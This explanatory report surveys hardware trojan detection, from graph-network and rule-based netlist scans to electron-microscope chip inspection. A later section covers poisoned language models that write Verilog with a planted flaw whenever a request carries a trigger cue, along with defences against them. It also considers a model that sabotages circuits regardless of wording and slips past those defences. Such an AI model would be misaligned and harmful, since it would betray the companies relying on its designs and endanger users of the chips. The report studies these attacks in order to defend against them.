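The 60% detection rate excludes the type of trojan that was hardest to tell from clean circuits. The full set contained 14 examples, and the original GNN4TJ missed nine and ran out of time on the other five, after more than four hours on each. Sreekumar and colleagues rebuilt the program that makes the graphs and trained the network on 884 clean designs and 3,536 trojaned ones, but a single rebuilt network still found nothing. They then trained four networks, one for each type of trojan, and flagged a design if any of the four did. The four networks together found 7 of the 14 examples, or 6 of the 10 that remain when the hardest type is excluded.

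Combining networks in this way also combines their false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 5% of clean designs and they made their mistakes independently, the four together would wrongly flag 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5%. The detection results for the 14 examples cover only trojaned designs, so they don't show the actual false-alarm rate.

Sreekumar and colleagues also ran 64 attempts to produce further trojans and report that the rebuilt detector's detection rate rose to 64%. That figure is misleading because it counts every attempt that didn't evade the detector as a detection. About 40% of the attempts failed because the circuit had errors or didn't work properly. Of the roughly 38 working trojans, 23 evaded the detector, so it detected only about 40% of them.

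TrojanGYM shows that a detector's high score on Trust-Hub is weak evidence that it will catch new trojans. Training on more varied examples helped, but the rebuilt detector still missed many of the new trojans.

Another problem is that Trust-Hub circuits are small. They have at most tens of thousands of gates, whereas commercial chips often have tens or hundreds of millions, according to Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026) in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*. The researchers trained three detectors on Trust-Hub and tested them on seven larger designs, the largest with 1.78 million points and 9.68 million connections, in which they had planted harmless imitations of trojans.

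A detector based on GNN4TJ couldn't process the four largest designs. On the second design, it was already no better than chance at finding the most rarely active parts. NetVGE, the best of the three, could process the largest designs, but its accuracy was only 49–70%. It could identify a suspicious region but not the exact trigger.

Popryho and colleagues think more training data alone won't solve this. A trigger and its payload can be far apart in a large circuit, and a graph network needs a lot of memory to follow long connections. Engineers can save memory by dividing the graph into pieces, but that may cut the connection the detector has to find. A company could run a detector on each block before combining the blocks, but it might then miss a trojan spread over several of them.

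### Recognizing known trojans among the gates

A company that buys a block as a netlist can't read its RTL. Synthesis may also have merged a trojan's gates with the gates around them. In a 2025 contest organized by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, entrants had to find trojans in such netlists. The contest used ten known types of trojan, eight from Trust-Hub.

Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu showed in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (September 2026) that simple rules could do this well. They studied the ten trojan types and wrote rules to recognize the structure each leaves after synthesis. Their program, LoRD, searched the contest's 60 hidden netlists, 40 with a trojan and 20 without.

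LoRD recognized all 40 trojaned netlists. On average, 96.5% of the gates it marked belonged to the trojan, and it found 96.3% of the trojan's gates. It processed all 60 netlists in under a minute. The researchers also trained a small language model on the contest's 30 public netlists. This model found 83% of the trojan gates, but only about 20% of the gates it marked were part of a trojan.

LoRD differed most from the contest entries on clean netlists. It correctly passed 19 of the 20, while the top five teams averaged 70%. All the teams had wrongly flagged the one that LoRD got wrong, so requiring several detectors to agree would not have prevented that mistake. With only 20 clean netlists, LoRD's actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The contest had already revealed which hidden netlists contained trojans, although Nader Tehrani and colleagues say they set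 LoRD's thresholds using only the public ones.

LoRD makes it easy to screen netlists for known trojans, and it doesn't need a golden reference or any training. But it has rules for only ten types of trojan, so it can miss others. Antivirus programs had the same weakness with fast16. A company should probably run such a scan anyway, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof that the circuit is safe.

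### Processors without a published design

Many companies buy finished processors and never see the RTL or the netlist, so they can't use any of these code-searching tools. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) instead runs programs on the processor to try to activate the trojan.

Their method starts with a public processor design that has the same instruction set as the purchased processor, or a similar one. The instruction set is the list of commands that programs can use, and its manual is usually public. The researchers run ordinary programs on a simulation of the public design and note which internal events rarely occur, such as an attempt to read memory at a misaligned address. A language model then writes programs intended to cause each rare event. If a program fails, the system returns the reason to the model and prompts it to try again. The buyer can run the successful programs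 on the purchased processor.

The researchers tested this on two other open processors, treating their designs as secret. Some internal signals were in their less common state, or changed value, at most 5% of the time. The programs triggered 253 of 304 of these rare events (83%) on one processor and 86 of 101 (85%) on the other.

Running several programs raises the chance that at least one causes an event. If each of n programs has an independent probability p of causing it, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For ten programs with a 20% chance each, it is 89%.

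Events that occur up to 5% of the time are much more common than the 64-bit trigger in the charging controller. Hasan and colleagues also tried triggers that required a sequence of events, with a combined probability as low as 4.6 × 10^-16, and coverage ranged from about 60% in the part of the processor that fetches instructions to nearly 100% in two other parts. Even the rarest of these sequences was over 8,000 times as likely as one particular 64-bit value. The programs also target events rather than particular data values, so they would have little chance of finding the controller's trigger value.

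With COVERT, a buyer who lacks the design no longer has to rely on random programs. However, the published percentages measure the share of possible triggers the tests reached, not the share of trojans they caught. The researchers could count the triggers because they could see inside both processors. A buyer could only guess the coverage, which would probably be lower if the purchased processor had features that the public design lacked.

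A test also has to detect the payload's effect. A buyer could catch wrong answers by comparing each program's result with that of a simulator based on the instruction-set manual. But a payload that leaks data might not change any result, so the test could activate the trojan and still pass.

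## Comparing finished chips with their layouts

Unlike most buyers, a company that designs a chip has the layout it sent to the factory. It can open a finished chip, photograph the circuitry and check whether it matches the layout. The basic techniques were well understood by 2023, but hardly anyone had published a complete case with its data. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) did so for four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, in a test where the searchers didn't know what to look for or where.

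### Altering the file instead of the chip

Thorben Moos, one of the researchers, had designed the chips during his doctoral work and had them manufactured. They span four generations of chip technology, called 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer processes with smaller features.

Nobody can build a trojan into a finished chip, so Moos changed the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. If the altered file shows an empty spot where the chip has a gate, the blue team sees the same mismatch as if a factory had added the gate.

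Designers assemble most digital circuits from standard cells, which are ready-made gates and other small circuits from a library for the factory's process. Filler cells, which contain no logic, close the gaps between them. The red team made ten changes per chip at random positions. According to the dataset record, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, four of the ten involved filler cells and made the chip seem to contain an extra logic cell. The other six made one logic cell seem to have replaced another. (One slide from the researchers' talk swaps the two numbers, but the results table agrees with the record.) The 40 changes were spread over 3,410,580 cells, or about one change per 85,000 cells. They stood in for trojans and did not have to do anything harmful.

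The cells are in the lowest layer of a chip, beneath the wiring, so the blue team approached them from the back. It milled and etched away the silicon, then took several thousand overlapping pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitched these into one image, then shifted and rotated it to line up with the layout. The software also had to correct for stitching errors, which had distorted the image slightly into a trapezoid.

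The software then cut out the picture of each cell. Where the layout called for a filler cell, the software looked for vias, which are vertical metal connections that show up as bright spots and indicate a logic cell. It compared each logic cell with a picture of another cell that had the same label, and checked the pattern of vias if necessary.

The layout specified only which type of cell belonged in each place. The reference for how each type should look came from the chip under test, so the method relies on most cells of each type being genuine, much as the toolpath test relied on most files being sound. It also compares only the cells, so it would not detect a change confined to the wiring above them.

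### What the blue team found

The slides by Puschner and colleagues give the results for each chip. The table combines the false alarms for added and replaced cells.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found (of 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Replaced cells found (of 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
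| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, or 92.5%. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, where the team found three of six. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate of replaced cells on that chip is 12% to 88%. On the three older chips, the team found all 18 replaced cells, but the true miss rate could still be as high as 15%.

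The 517 false alarms work out to about one in 6,600 cells. Ruhr University Bochum reports about 500 in "more than 1.5 million" standard cells, or one in 3,000, perhaps because it left out the filler cells. Both rates are very low, but only 7% of the flags were correct, because so few cells had been changed.

That matters less here than it did for toolpaths, because a person can resolve most flags by looking at two small pictures. At 30 seconds each, the 367 flags on the 28 nm chip would take about three hours to check, on top of 36 hours of imaging. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, which would explain nearly a third of the false alarms. A single hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. The researchers expect that a clean room would help.

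### Cells that look alike

Puschner and colleagues hoped that sharper pictures or better software would catch the changes they missed. Steffen Becker, a member of the team, told the trade fair COMPAMED in an interview that a better microscope is a multi-million-dollar investment. At that price, it is worth knowing whether the pictures caused the misses.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) returned to the same images to find out. For each type of cell, they aligned up to 50 images and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. They then compared cell types with the same width but different functions, scoring each pair by the share of vias that coincide. For example, 12 out of 16 gives a score of 0.75.

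Most pairs of cells were easy to tell apart, but the 28 nm library contained five pairs with identical via patterns, and the 90 and 40 nm libraries contained one each. The average similarity score was 0.5 at 28 nm and between 0.35 and 0.37 in the older libraries. So the pictures were part of the problem, but the cells had also become more alike. Sharper pictures can't separate identical via patterns, though faint differences elsewhere in the cell might distinguish some of these pairs.

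This makes the 92.5% figure a weaker guide to real sabotage. The red team placed its changes at random, whereas a saboteur who knew the library could swap cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues designed two processor layouts, which they never manufactured, to show that a few such swaps could defeat a security check and still escape this kind of inspection.

Their own detector flags a cell that fits another type better than the type on its label, rather than any cell that looks wrong. A speck of dust makes a cell fit every type worse, so dust is less likely to cause a false alarm.

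This detector found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the blue team missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip. They rose from 11 to 16 on the 40 nm chip, although the paper's text reports an improvement on three of the four chips. On the 65 nm chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software misidentified bright blemishes as vias. Checking those alarms at 30 seconds each would take over 40 hours. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using the two methods together, because the methods tend to fail on different pictures.

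The perfect score is also weaker evidence than a new blind test would be, because Moos, who had planted the changes, was a co-author, and the 2023 paper had already printed pictures of changed cells.

The most useful result may be that designers can avoid the problem by leaving the look-alike cells out of a chip. Excluding nine types from the 28 nm processor increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A saboteur at the factory could still use the excluded cells, but only in place of cells that look different. For each library, finding the look-alikes takes a person a few hours, plus up to about a day of computing on a laptop.

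Machine learning may help with noisy pictures, even if it can't separate identical patterns. In *DEEP-LENS*, Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2026) trained a network to redraw a chip's shapes from pictures full of noise and debris, and they report over 91% accuracy in detecting changed shapes. They used 80% of their pictures for training and the rest for testing, but all the pictures came from one patch about 0.156 mm on each side, roughly 0.2% of the chip, so the result may not carry over to other chips. If the network also misjudged 9% of unchanged cells, a chip with a million such cells would produce 90,000 false alarms.

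### What it costs to look

The inspection destroys the chip, so a company has to judge the chips it sells by inspecting others from the same batch. Becker told COMPAMED that checking a few randomly chosen chips could rule out trojans in a batch with high probability, but that it is worth the expense only when there is already a concrete suspicion.

The number of chips inspectors need to open depends on how the sabotage happened. If someone altered the layout at the factory before production, opening one chip may be enough, as with propellers printed from the same altered file. If someone slipped altered chips into a shipment, most of the batch may be sound. If 1% of the chips are altered and the inspection never misses an alteration, opening ten chips gives a 9.6% chance of finding an altered one, and reaching a 95% chance requires opening 299. Photographing 299 chips at 36 hours each would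 take one microscope about 15 months.

The imaged area of the 28 nm chip was just under one square millimetre. At the same speed, imaging a 100-square-millimetre chip would take about 156 days. Using several microscopes or a faster one would shorten that.

X-ray methods could one day let people inspect a chip and then use it. According to Dorschel and colleagues, existing non-destructive methods either need a synchrotron (a kind of particle accelerator) or can't show enough detail.

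### Changes to the doping

An older dispute concerns sabotage that changes no visible shape. Chipmakers add traces of other elements to silicon, a process called doping, which determines how each part of a transistor conducts. Georg Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) argued in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, an extended version of a 2013 paper, that a factory could change what a gate does by altering only its doping. The wiring would look correct, so the trojan would escape detailed optical inspection and comparison with a chip known to be good. By optical inspection they meant photographing each layer, including with an electron microscope.

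The researchers made their case with two security circuits, one derived from the random-number generator in an Intel processor. They conceded that a "dedicated setup" might eventually reveal the doping, but thought this impractical for a large design with millions of tiny transistors. Threatpost went further in its headline, *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*.

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) reported in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that dopant-level changes are visible after all. They tested a chip whose circuits use the same principle, originally to protect against copying. They removed its layers down to the contacts, the small metal plugs that touch the transistors, and imaged it with an optical microscope, an electron microscope and a focused ion beam.

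A contact's brightness in the electron microscope depended on the doping beneath it. Engineers who investigate failed chips already used this effect, called passive voltage contrast. The electron microscope's images distinguished all four combinations of doping in a transistor's active region and the surrounding silicon. The ion beam's images distinguished only some of them, but enough to detect the changes.

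Becker and colleagues were wrong if their claim covers electron microscopes in general, but their doubts about the effort required have held up better. Sugawara and colleagues agree that doping changes can make detection harder, because finding them requires photographing the contact layer, which takes up to 16 times as many pictures as a metal layer. If the same factor applied to the 28 nm chip in the Bochum test, imaging would take 24 days instead of 36 hours. Sugawara and colleagues also used a chip made for their experiment, so their results don't show how often the method would miss a few altered transistors among millions.

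The dispute was still relevant in 2026, when Dorschel and colleagues wrote that images showing the doping could distinguish some of the cells that look identical in their own images. They expected that taking such images evenly across a whole chip would be extremely costly, and left the method out of their study.

### A layout that someone has to trust

Both studies of the Bochum images assume that the original layout is sound. Puschner and colleagues place the saboteur in the factory or in transport. Dorschel and colleagues explicitly exclude dishonest employees at the design company, compromised design software and malicious blocks bought from other firms.

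The red team's test shows why this assumption matters. The chips were as Moos had designed them, but the red team had altered the files that the blue team used as its reference, so all 37 correct finds were errors in those files. The software still found them because a comparison can detect a difference without showing which side is wrong. The blue team could call the chips sabotaged only because the test's rules required it to trust the files.

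The inspection can show that the factory built the design it was sent, but not that the design was sound. Like the printer monitors, it would miss a flaw that an AI model had put into the original design. Even a perfect microscope wouldn't help, because the chip would still match its layout.

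## AI models trained to write flawed circuits

Language models wrote some of the trojans in the previous tests, but the researchers had openly asked for them. A chip company could face a harder problem if the model writing its circuits adds flaws that nobody at the company requested. *RTL-Breaker* (Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of such a model.

Researchers further trained Llama-3-8B, a small language model that anyone can download, on requests paired with Verilog code. In some of the pairs, the request contained a certain cue and the circuit contained a flaw. The trained model then wrote flawed circuits when a request contained the cue and normal ones otherwise. Security researchers call this hidden behavior a backdoor and the cue its trigger. This trigger is part of the request to the model, whereas a hardware trojan's trigger is a condition inside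 the finished circuit.

The attacker in this scenario controls only some of the training data, which is realistic because developers often train these models on code from public collections. *RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026) adds that companies with secret designs may prefer to run a small model on their own computers. They may then download one that somebody else trained, with no way to check its full training history.

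### A normal score on VerilogEval

VerilogEval is the usual test of whether a model writes working Verilog. Each task describes a circuit and its inputs and outputs. The model writes the code, and a simulation compares the circuit's outputs with the expected ones. Mankali and colleagues had their models attempt each task ten times and scored them by pass@1, the average share of attempts that passed.

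The study covered five kinds of backdoor. For two of them, it reports the ratio of the poisoned model's score to the clean model's, 0.97 and 0.95, but not the scores themselves. The current version of the benchmark has 156 tasks, so if a clean model solved 62 of them, a ratio of 0.95 would mean the poisoned one solved 59. Two clean models could easily differ by three tasks.

A poisoned model scores well mainly because the benchmark's requests are unlikely to contain the cue. If a cue appeared in one request out of 10,000, a benchmark of 156 tasks would have only a 1.5% chance of including it. Mankali and colleagues recommend that benchmarks use more varied wording, but no benchmark can include every possible cue.

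Even a benchmark that contained the cue could miss the flaw. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, poisoned three other models and put the cue into every VerilogEval request. One of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote the planted flaw in 88–94% of its answers, depending on the type of cue. It still passed 44–47% of the tasks, while a clean version given the requests without the cue passed 42%. The benchmark checks only the circuit's outputs, which the flaw didn't change. In one of the RTL-Breaker cases, the flawed circuit also gave correct answers but was less efficient.

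But VerilogEval is only an early check. Chip companies also run their own tests and often compare a circuit with a reference model of how it should behave. Mankali and colleagues acknowledge that these steps offer some protection, but they did not test whether the steps would catch the flaws. Some of the flaws changed the circuit's output for particular inputs, so an equivalence check against a sound reference would have exposed them.

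### Comparing two versions of the request

Yang and colleagues' February 2026 paper mainly proposes a defence, which assumes that the cue is in wording that doesn't affect what the circuit must do. A request for the charging controller might specify a temperature limit, which is a functional requirement, and also ask for tidy code, which is not. The researchers argue that attackers will usually avoid functional requirements because changing them could make the circuit fail its tests, and because attackers can't predict which functions a victim will ask for.

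In the first step of the defence, a small language model reduces the request to its functional requirements. Two engineers annotated 100 examples by hand to show what to keep, GPT-4o annotated thousands more in the same way, and GPT-5 filtered out the poor ones.

The circuit-writing model then produces its code one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Normally it scores every possible next token and picks one with a high score. Under the defence it calculates two sets of scores, one from the full request and one from the reduced request. The software measures the distance D between the two sets by squaring the difference between each token's two scores, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

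Finally, the software combines the two scores for each token. If f is the score from the full request and s is the score from the reduced one, the combined score is s + e^(−βD)(f − s). The constant β sets how strict the defence is and defaults to 1.5. At that default, the combined score keeps 86% of the difference between f and s when D is 0.1, but only 5% when D is 2, so at the higher value the model works almost entirely from the reduced request.

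A stronger backdoor therefore loses a larger share of its effect. If a cue shifts the scores by Δ and D is about equal to Δ, the remaining shift is Δe^(−βΔ). This reaches its maximum of 1/(βe), or about 0.25 at the default setting, when Δ = 1/β. The limit holds only if the cue lies outside the functional requirements and accounts for nearly all of D.

The software keeps the full request because the extra wording often gives the model useful guidance and because the reduction isn't perfect. Two engineers reviewed 100 reduced requests and judged 80 complete. Another 17 had lost a minor requirement or kept some unnecessary wording, and 3 had lost something important.

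### What the defence achieved

Yang and colleagues tested three ways of planting a backdoor, including RTL-Breaker's. They measured the attack success rate, which is how often requests containing the cue produced the planted flaw. The table gives the average rate across the three methods on VerilogEval, and compares the defence with asking GPT-5 to reword each request.

| Model | No defence | Rewording by GPT-5 | Semantic Consensus Decoding |
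|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 88.9% | 26.1% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 86.5% | 24.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 92.1% | 21.4% | 3.4% |

The difference was largest for RTL-Breaker's method. When GPT-5 did the rewording, the models still wrote the flaw in 46–51% of cases, because GPT-5 often replaced the cue with a similar one. With the new defence, the rate was 2.4% for CodeLlama and zero for the other two models. On ResBench, a set of 56 more realistic tasks, the paper gives the overall average as 1.39% in one place and 2.57% in another.

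The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-Coder models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models learned the backdoor more thoroughly. Without a defence, the backdoor's average success rate rose from 79% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest, but the defence kept it below 5% for both. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, and nobody has shown that the defence works equally well on them.

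The defence seems to do little harm to ordinary code quality. With it, the poisoned DeepSeek and Qwen models passed 42.5% and 44.7% of the VerilogEval tasks, compared with 41.9% and 45.9% without it. CodeLlama appeared to improve from 35.9% to 44.2%, but that gain is doubtful. Its reported attack success rate with the defence is 6.82%, which would be 10.6 of 156 tasks, not a whole number. The published percentages fit totals of 132 and 84 tasks instead, so the test may have left out some tasks, possibly the harder ones.

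All these requests contained a cue. The paper doesn't report how the defence affects requests without one, which would be nearly all of an ordinary company's requests. The effect is probably small, since D should be low when the extra wording matters little, but a company would want to measure it.

The defence requires a modest amount of extra computation. The circuit-writing model has to process two requests at every step, but a 7-billion-parameter model can still write 512 tokens in about 1.5 seconds on one graphics card. A bigger obstacle is that the defence needs the model's score for every token, so customers who receive only finished text from an AI company can't use it unless the company runs it for them.

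### Backdoors that it doesn't cover

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could put the cue into a functional requirement. The reduced request would then probably contain the cue as well, and the two sets of scores would agree. They didn't test the defence against this attack.

They did try withholding the written request and giving the model only the circuit's name, inputs and outputs. This removed the planted flaw completely, but Qwen's VerilogEval score fell from 45.9% to 17.1%. An adder and a multiplier can have the same inputs and outputs, so the model often had to guess what to build.

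The attack success rate also counts only the flaw that the researchers planted. They note that their software could miss other kinds of trojan. For important chips, they recommend following the defence with ordinary tests, formal verification and trojan detectors that search circuit code.

The defence would also miss a model that sabotages circuits however the request is worded. Both versions of the request would produce the same flaw, so D would stay near zero and the software would treat the flaw as normal output. Because the defence detects suspicious influence from part of the request, it can't detect sabotage that comes from the model's own tendencies.

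### Cleaning the training data or the model

Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, tried removing the poisoned examples before training two models, with 13 and 14 billion parameters. A graph network rejected suspicious circuits, and a text-scoring program chose the safest-looking wording for the remaining requests.

This barely reduced the attack success rate, which fell from 94% to 91% for one model and from 96% to 94% for the other. The filter evidently left enough poisoned examples for the models to learn the backdoor. When the researchers also had a language model reword each request before the circuit-writing model saw it, the rates fell to 33% and 37%. Rewording alone achieved most of that reduction. The combined defence hardly changed VerilogEval scores.

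Stricter filtering of the training code can make a model perform worse. Mankali and colleagues considered removing all comments, since a comment can carry a cue, but a model trained without comments scored lower on VerilogEval by a factor of 1.62.

The RTLGuard method cleans the model instead of the data. A company trains a small model on a few trusted examples, then trains the suspect model to imitate the small one. Because the small model serves as a golden reference for behaviour, the company doesn't need to know the cue or see the original training data, but it must be sure that its own examples are sound. Rezakhani and colleagues report that this greatly reduces the attack success rate without making the code worse.

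### How often ordinary models write insecure circuits

If a company finds a flaw in a circuit that an AI model wrote, it can judge whether somebody planted the flaw partly by how often models make the same mistake by accident.

*LeakyHDL* (Awal, Di Campli et al., 2026) investigated security vulnerabilities in circuit code written by language models. Its listed topics include cryptographic hardware and side channels. An encryption circuit that produces correct results can still leak its secret key through a side channel such as its power use. *HardSecBench* (2026) likewise notes that code can meet its functional specification and still contain vulnerabilities.

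*Unsaid, Unsafe?* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), published in August by the four researchers who developed Semantic Consensus Decoding, tested circuits written by five language models. The researchers took 98 circuits from open-source chip projects and described what each should do, without mentioning security. Each model then wrote every circuit in four programming languages. One set of tests checked whether the circuit worked, and another looked for specific weaknesses, such as an encryption circuit leaving a secret in memory after it finishes.

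| Model | Passed functional tests | Passed security tests | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 73.4% | 14.5% | 8.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.2% | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.4% | 20.1% | 16.1% |
| Mimo-v2.5-Pro | 74.2% | 28.7% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 78.2% | 35.4% | 31.5% |

On average, 76.3% of the circuits worked, but only 19.0% both worked and passed the security tests. About three quarters of the working circuits had a security weakness. The models ran without extended reasoning, and newer models may do better. But more capable models weren't reliably safer, since MiniMax-M3 had the highest functional score and one of the lower security scores.

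These may not all be the models' mistakes, because nobody had asked for the missing protections. Real specifications often omit them too. In OpenTitan, one of the projects that supplied the circuits, engineers list security measures in separate configuration files. The researchers counted 283 such measures and found none that appeared only in the functional description. A human engineer on the project would know to look in those files, but a model given only the description would not see them.

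Telling the models which weakness to avoid raised the average security score from 23.3% to 59.4%. The models could evidently write many of the protections but left them out unless prompted. The instruction also lowered the functional score from 76.3% to 60.1%, so only about half the circuits passed both sets of tests. The researchers' method, which works out the missing requirements and then revises a finished draft, raised that share to 61.6%.

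### Telling sabotage from error

These accidental weaknesses, such as a secret left in memory, are often the kind that a saboteur would want.

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor that produces this flaw in 95% of its circuits, and clean models make the same mistake in 75% of theirs. Finding the flaw raises the chance that the model has the backdoor only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 790. If clean models made the mistake in only 1% of circuits, finding it would raise the chance to about 9%, so an accident would still be much more likely.

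A flaw is better evidence of sabotage when it requires extra circuitry that has no obvious purpose. A model can easily leave out the logic that erases a register, but it is less likely to accidentally add a circuit that recognizes one 64-bit value and then switches off the temperature limit. Still, engineers sometimes include odd-looking circuitry for testing, and a model may copy it from its training data.

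If the specification names the required protections, a missing one is somewhat clearer evidence of sabotage, because the omission can't be blamed on an incomplete specification. It could still be an ordinary error, since the models in the August study failed about 40% of the security tests even when told which weakness to avoid.

The company can fix the circuit before it knows whether the flaw was intentional, but intent affects what it should do next. A mistake calls for a better specification or another test, while a backdoor is a reason to re-examine every circuit the model has written.

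### Asking for the same circuit again

Language models usually give a different answer each time, so an engineer could request the controller 20 times and see how often the flaw returns. A flaw that keeps returning is more than a one-off slip, but it may still come from a lack of skill rather than sabotage. *Unsaid, Unsafe?* ran every task five times, and each model's average security score had a standard deviation of at most 1.5 percentage points between runs. The models made mistakes at a steady rate, but the averages don't show whether they failed on the same circuits each time.

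A model may have a backdoor even if the flaw appears in only some of its answers. In one experiment in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, poisoned models had learned the backdoor only weakly and produced the planted flaw in 46% of their answers to requests containing the cue.

Repeating a request is least useful when it doesn't contain the cue, because a well-made backdoor would then stay hidden in nearly every answer. The flaw might still appear occasionally. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024), a study of models that write programs for robots, found that poisoned models sometimes produced the planted defect without the cue. If that happened in 2% of answers, 10 attempts would have an 18% chance of revealing it and 100 attempts an 87% chance. The engineer would still have to recognize the flaw among ordinary errors. In the same study, both poisoned and unpoisoned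 models produced faults such as endless loops at a low rate.

Rewording a request without changing its requirements is more informative than repeating it. If 18 of 20 circuits contain the flaw with the original wording and only 1 of 20 with the new wording, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the engineer would have good reason to suspect that something in the original wording causes the flaw. Similar results for both wordings would be less conclusive, because GPT-5's rewording often failed to remove the effect of RTL-Breaker's cue.

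The new wording also must not hint at security. In the August study, naming a weakness changed how often ordinary models avoided it, so a large difference could appear without a backdoor. Even without such hints, the comparison can't show whether the difference was deliberate. A model might write worse circuits after a certain phrase because somebody planted the association, or because the public code it learned from happened to be worse wherever that phrase appeared.

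### Models that write CAD programs or toolpaths

There appears to be no comparable published study of a model trained to write flawed CAD programs or toolpaths. The robot study is the closest, since its models wrote programs that control physical machines, but the models didn't design objects.

The results for circuits are therefore only indirect evidence about brackets and propellers. A poisoned CAD model would probably score normally on a benchmark like BenchCAD if its requests didn't contain the cue, for the same reason that poisoned models do well on VerilogEval. Nobody has measured how often inspectors, simulations or load tests would catch the flawed parts, or how often ordinary CAD models weaken a part in the same way by accident.

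## Formal verification of circuits and shapes

In May 2025 Google announced that an AI system had improved an arithmetic circuit in the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), its own chip for AI. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the system, in which language models write programs, automatic tests score them, and the best programs become the starting point for new attempts. The circuit helps multiply matrices, and engineers had already optimized it heavily. AlphaEvolve rewrote the circuit's Verilog code and removed some unnecessary bits to save area and power.

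According to Google DeepMind, such a proposal must pass "robust verification methods" that confirm the circuit still works correctly. TPU designers validated this one, and it went into an upcoming TPU. The synthesis software that turns the code into gates independently found the same unnecessary bits, so the saving was less impressive than it may sound. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. It also quotes Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, describing an AlphaEvolve circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. That may be a different circuit, since removing unnecessary bits is not very counterintuitive.

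It can be hard to tell whether a bit is unnecessary. Suppose a circuit multiplies two 8-bit integers between −128 and 127 and stores the result in 16 bits. Fifteen bits can hold every integer from −16,384 to 16,383, which covers every result except −128 × −128 = 16,384. If an engineer removes the sixteenth bit, the circuit gives the wrong answer for one of the 65,536 possible input pairs. A computer can easily test all of them. With 32-bit inputs, the same mistake affects one pair in 2^64, so random tests are as unlikely to find it as they are to find a hardware trojan with a 64-bit trigger.

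Formal verification proves a statement about every input instead of testing only some of them. Google DeepMind did not name its verification methods in either of its announcements. Engineers usually verify a rewritten circuit by equivalence checking, which they also use to compare a netlist with its RTL.

### Proving that two circuits agree

Suppose a circuit has two inputs, a and b, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A correct rewrite outputs 1 when at least one input is 1 and they are not both 1. A faulty rewrite omits the last condition.

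| a | b | Original | Correct rewrite | Faulty rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To compare two of these circuits, an engineer feeds both the same inputs and connects their outputs to a gate that outputs 1 only when they differ. Engineers call the joined circuit a miter. If no input can make the miter output 1, the two circuits are equivalent.

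Four rows are easy to check by hand, but a circuit with 64 inputs has 2^64 rows. Software called a SAT solver can avoid checking every row by assuming that the outputs differ and deriving what follows. For the correct rewrite, if the original outputs 1, exactly one input is 1, so the rewrite also outputs 1. If the original outputs 0, the inputs are both 0 or both 1, and the rewrite outputs 0 either way. Both cases contradict the assumption, so no input makes the outputs differ. For the faulty rewrite, the solver returns the counterexample a = 1, b = 1, which the engineer can confirm by running both circuits on those inputs.

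In a large circuit, the solver also has to guess by setting a wire to 0 or 1, following the consequences and backing up when it reaches a contradiction. Practical solvers then identify which guesses caused the contradiction and record a rule that forbids that combination, a method called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). If the values of only three out of 64 input bits caused the contradiction, the new rule excludes an eighth of all inputs, or about 2.3 × 10^18.

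The miter has to compare the new design with a golden reference, which is a design that engineers already trust. Google's engineers had one because AlphaEvolve changed an existing circuit, but a charging controller that an AI system writes from scratch has none.

### Why a rare trigger is no harder to find

Suppose a company has a sound controller and compares it with a version in which one 64-bit value switches off the temperature limit. Random tests would take centuries to hit that value, and even then they would expose the difference only if the temperature reading was above the limit at the same moment.

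The solver works backwards from a difference in the outputs, which can occur only if the temperature reading is too high and the circuitry that detects the trigger value outputs 1. That circuitry outputs 1 only if every bit matches, so the solver can work out the value one bit at a time. After 64 such steps, it has the whole value, along with a temperature reading that exposes the payload. The solver's difficulty depends on how the circuit is built, and hardly at all on how rarely the trigger occurs. A 128-bit trigger would make random testing 2^64 times slower but would add only 64 steps for the solver.

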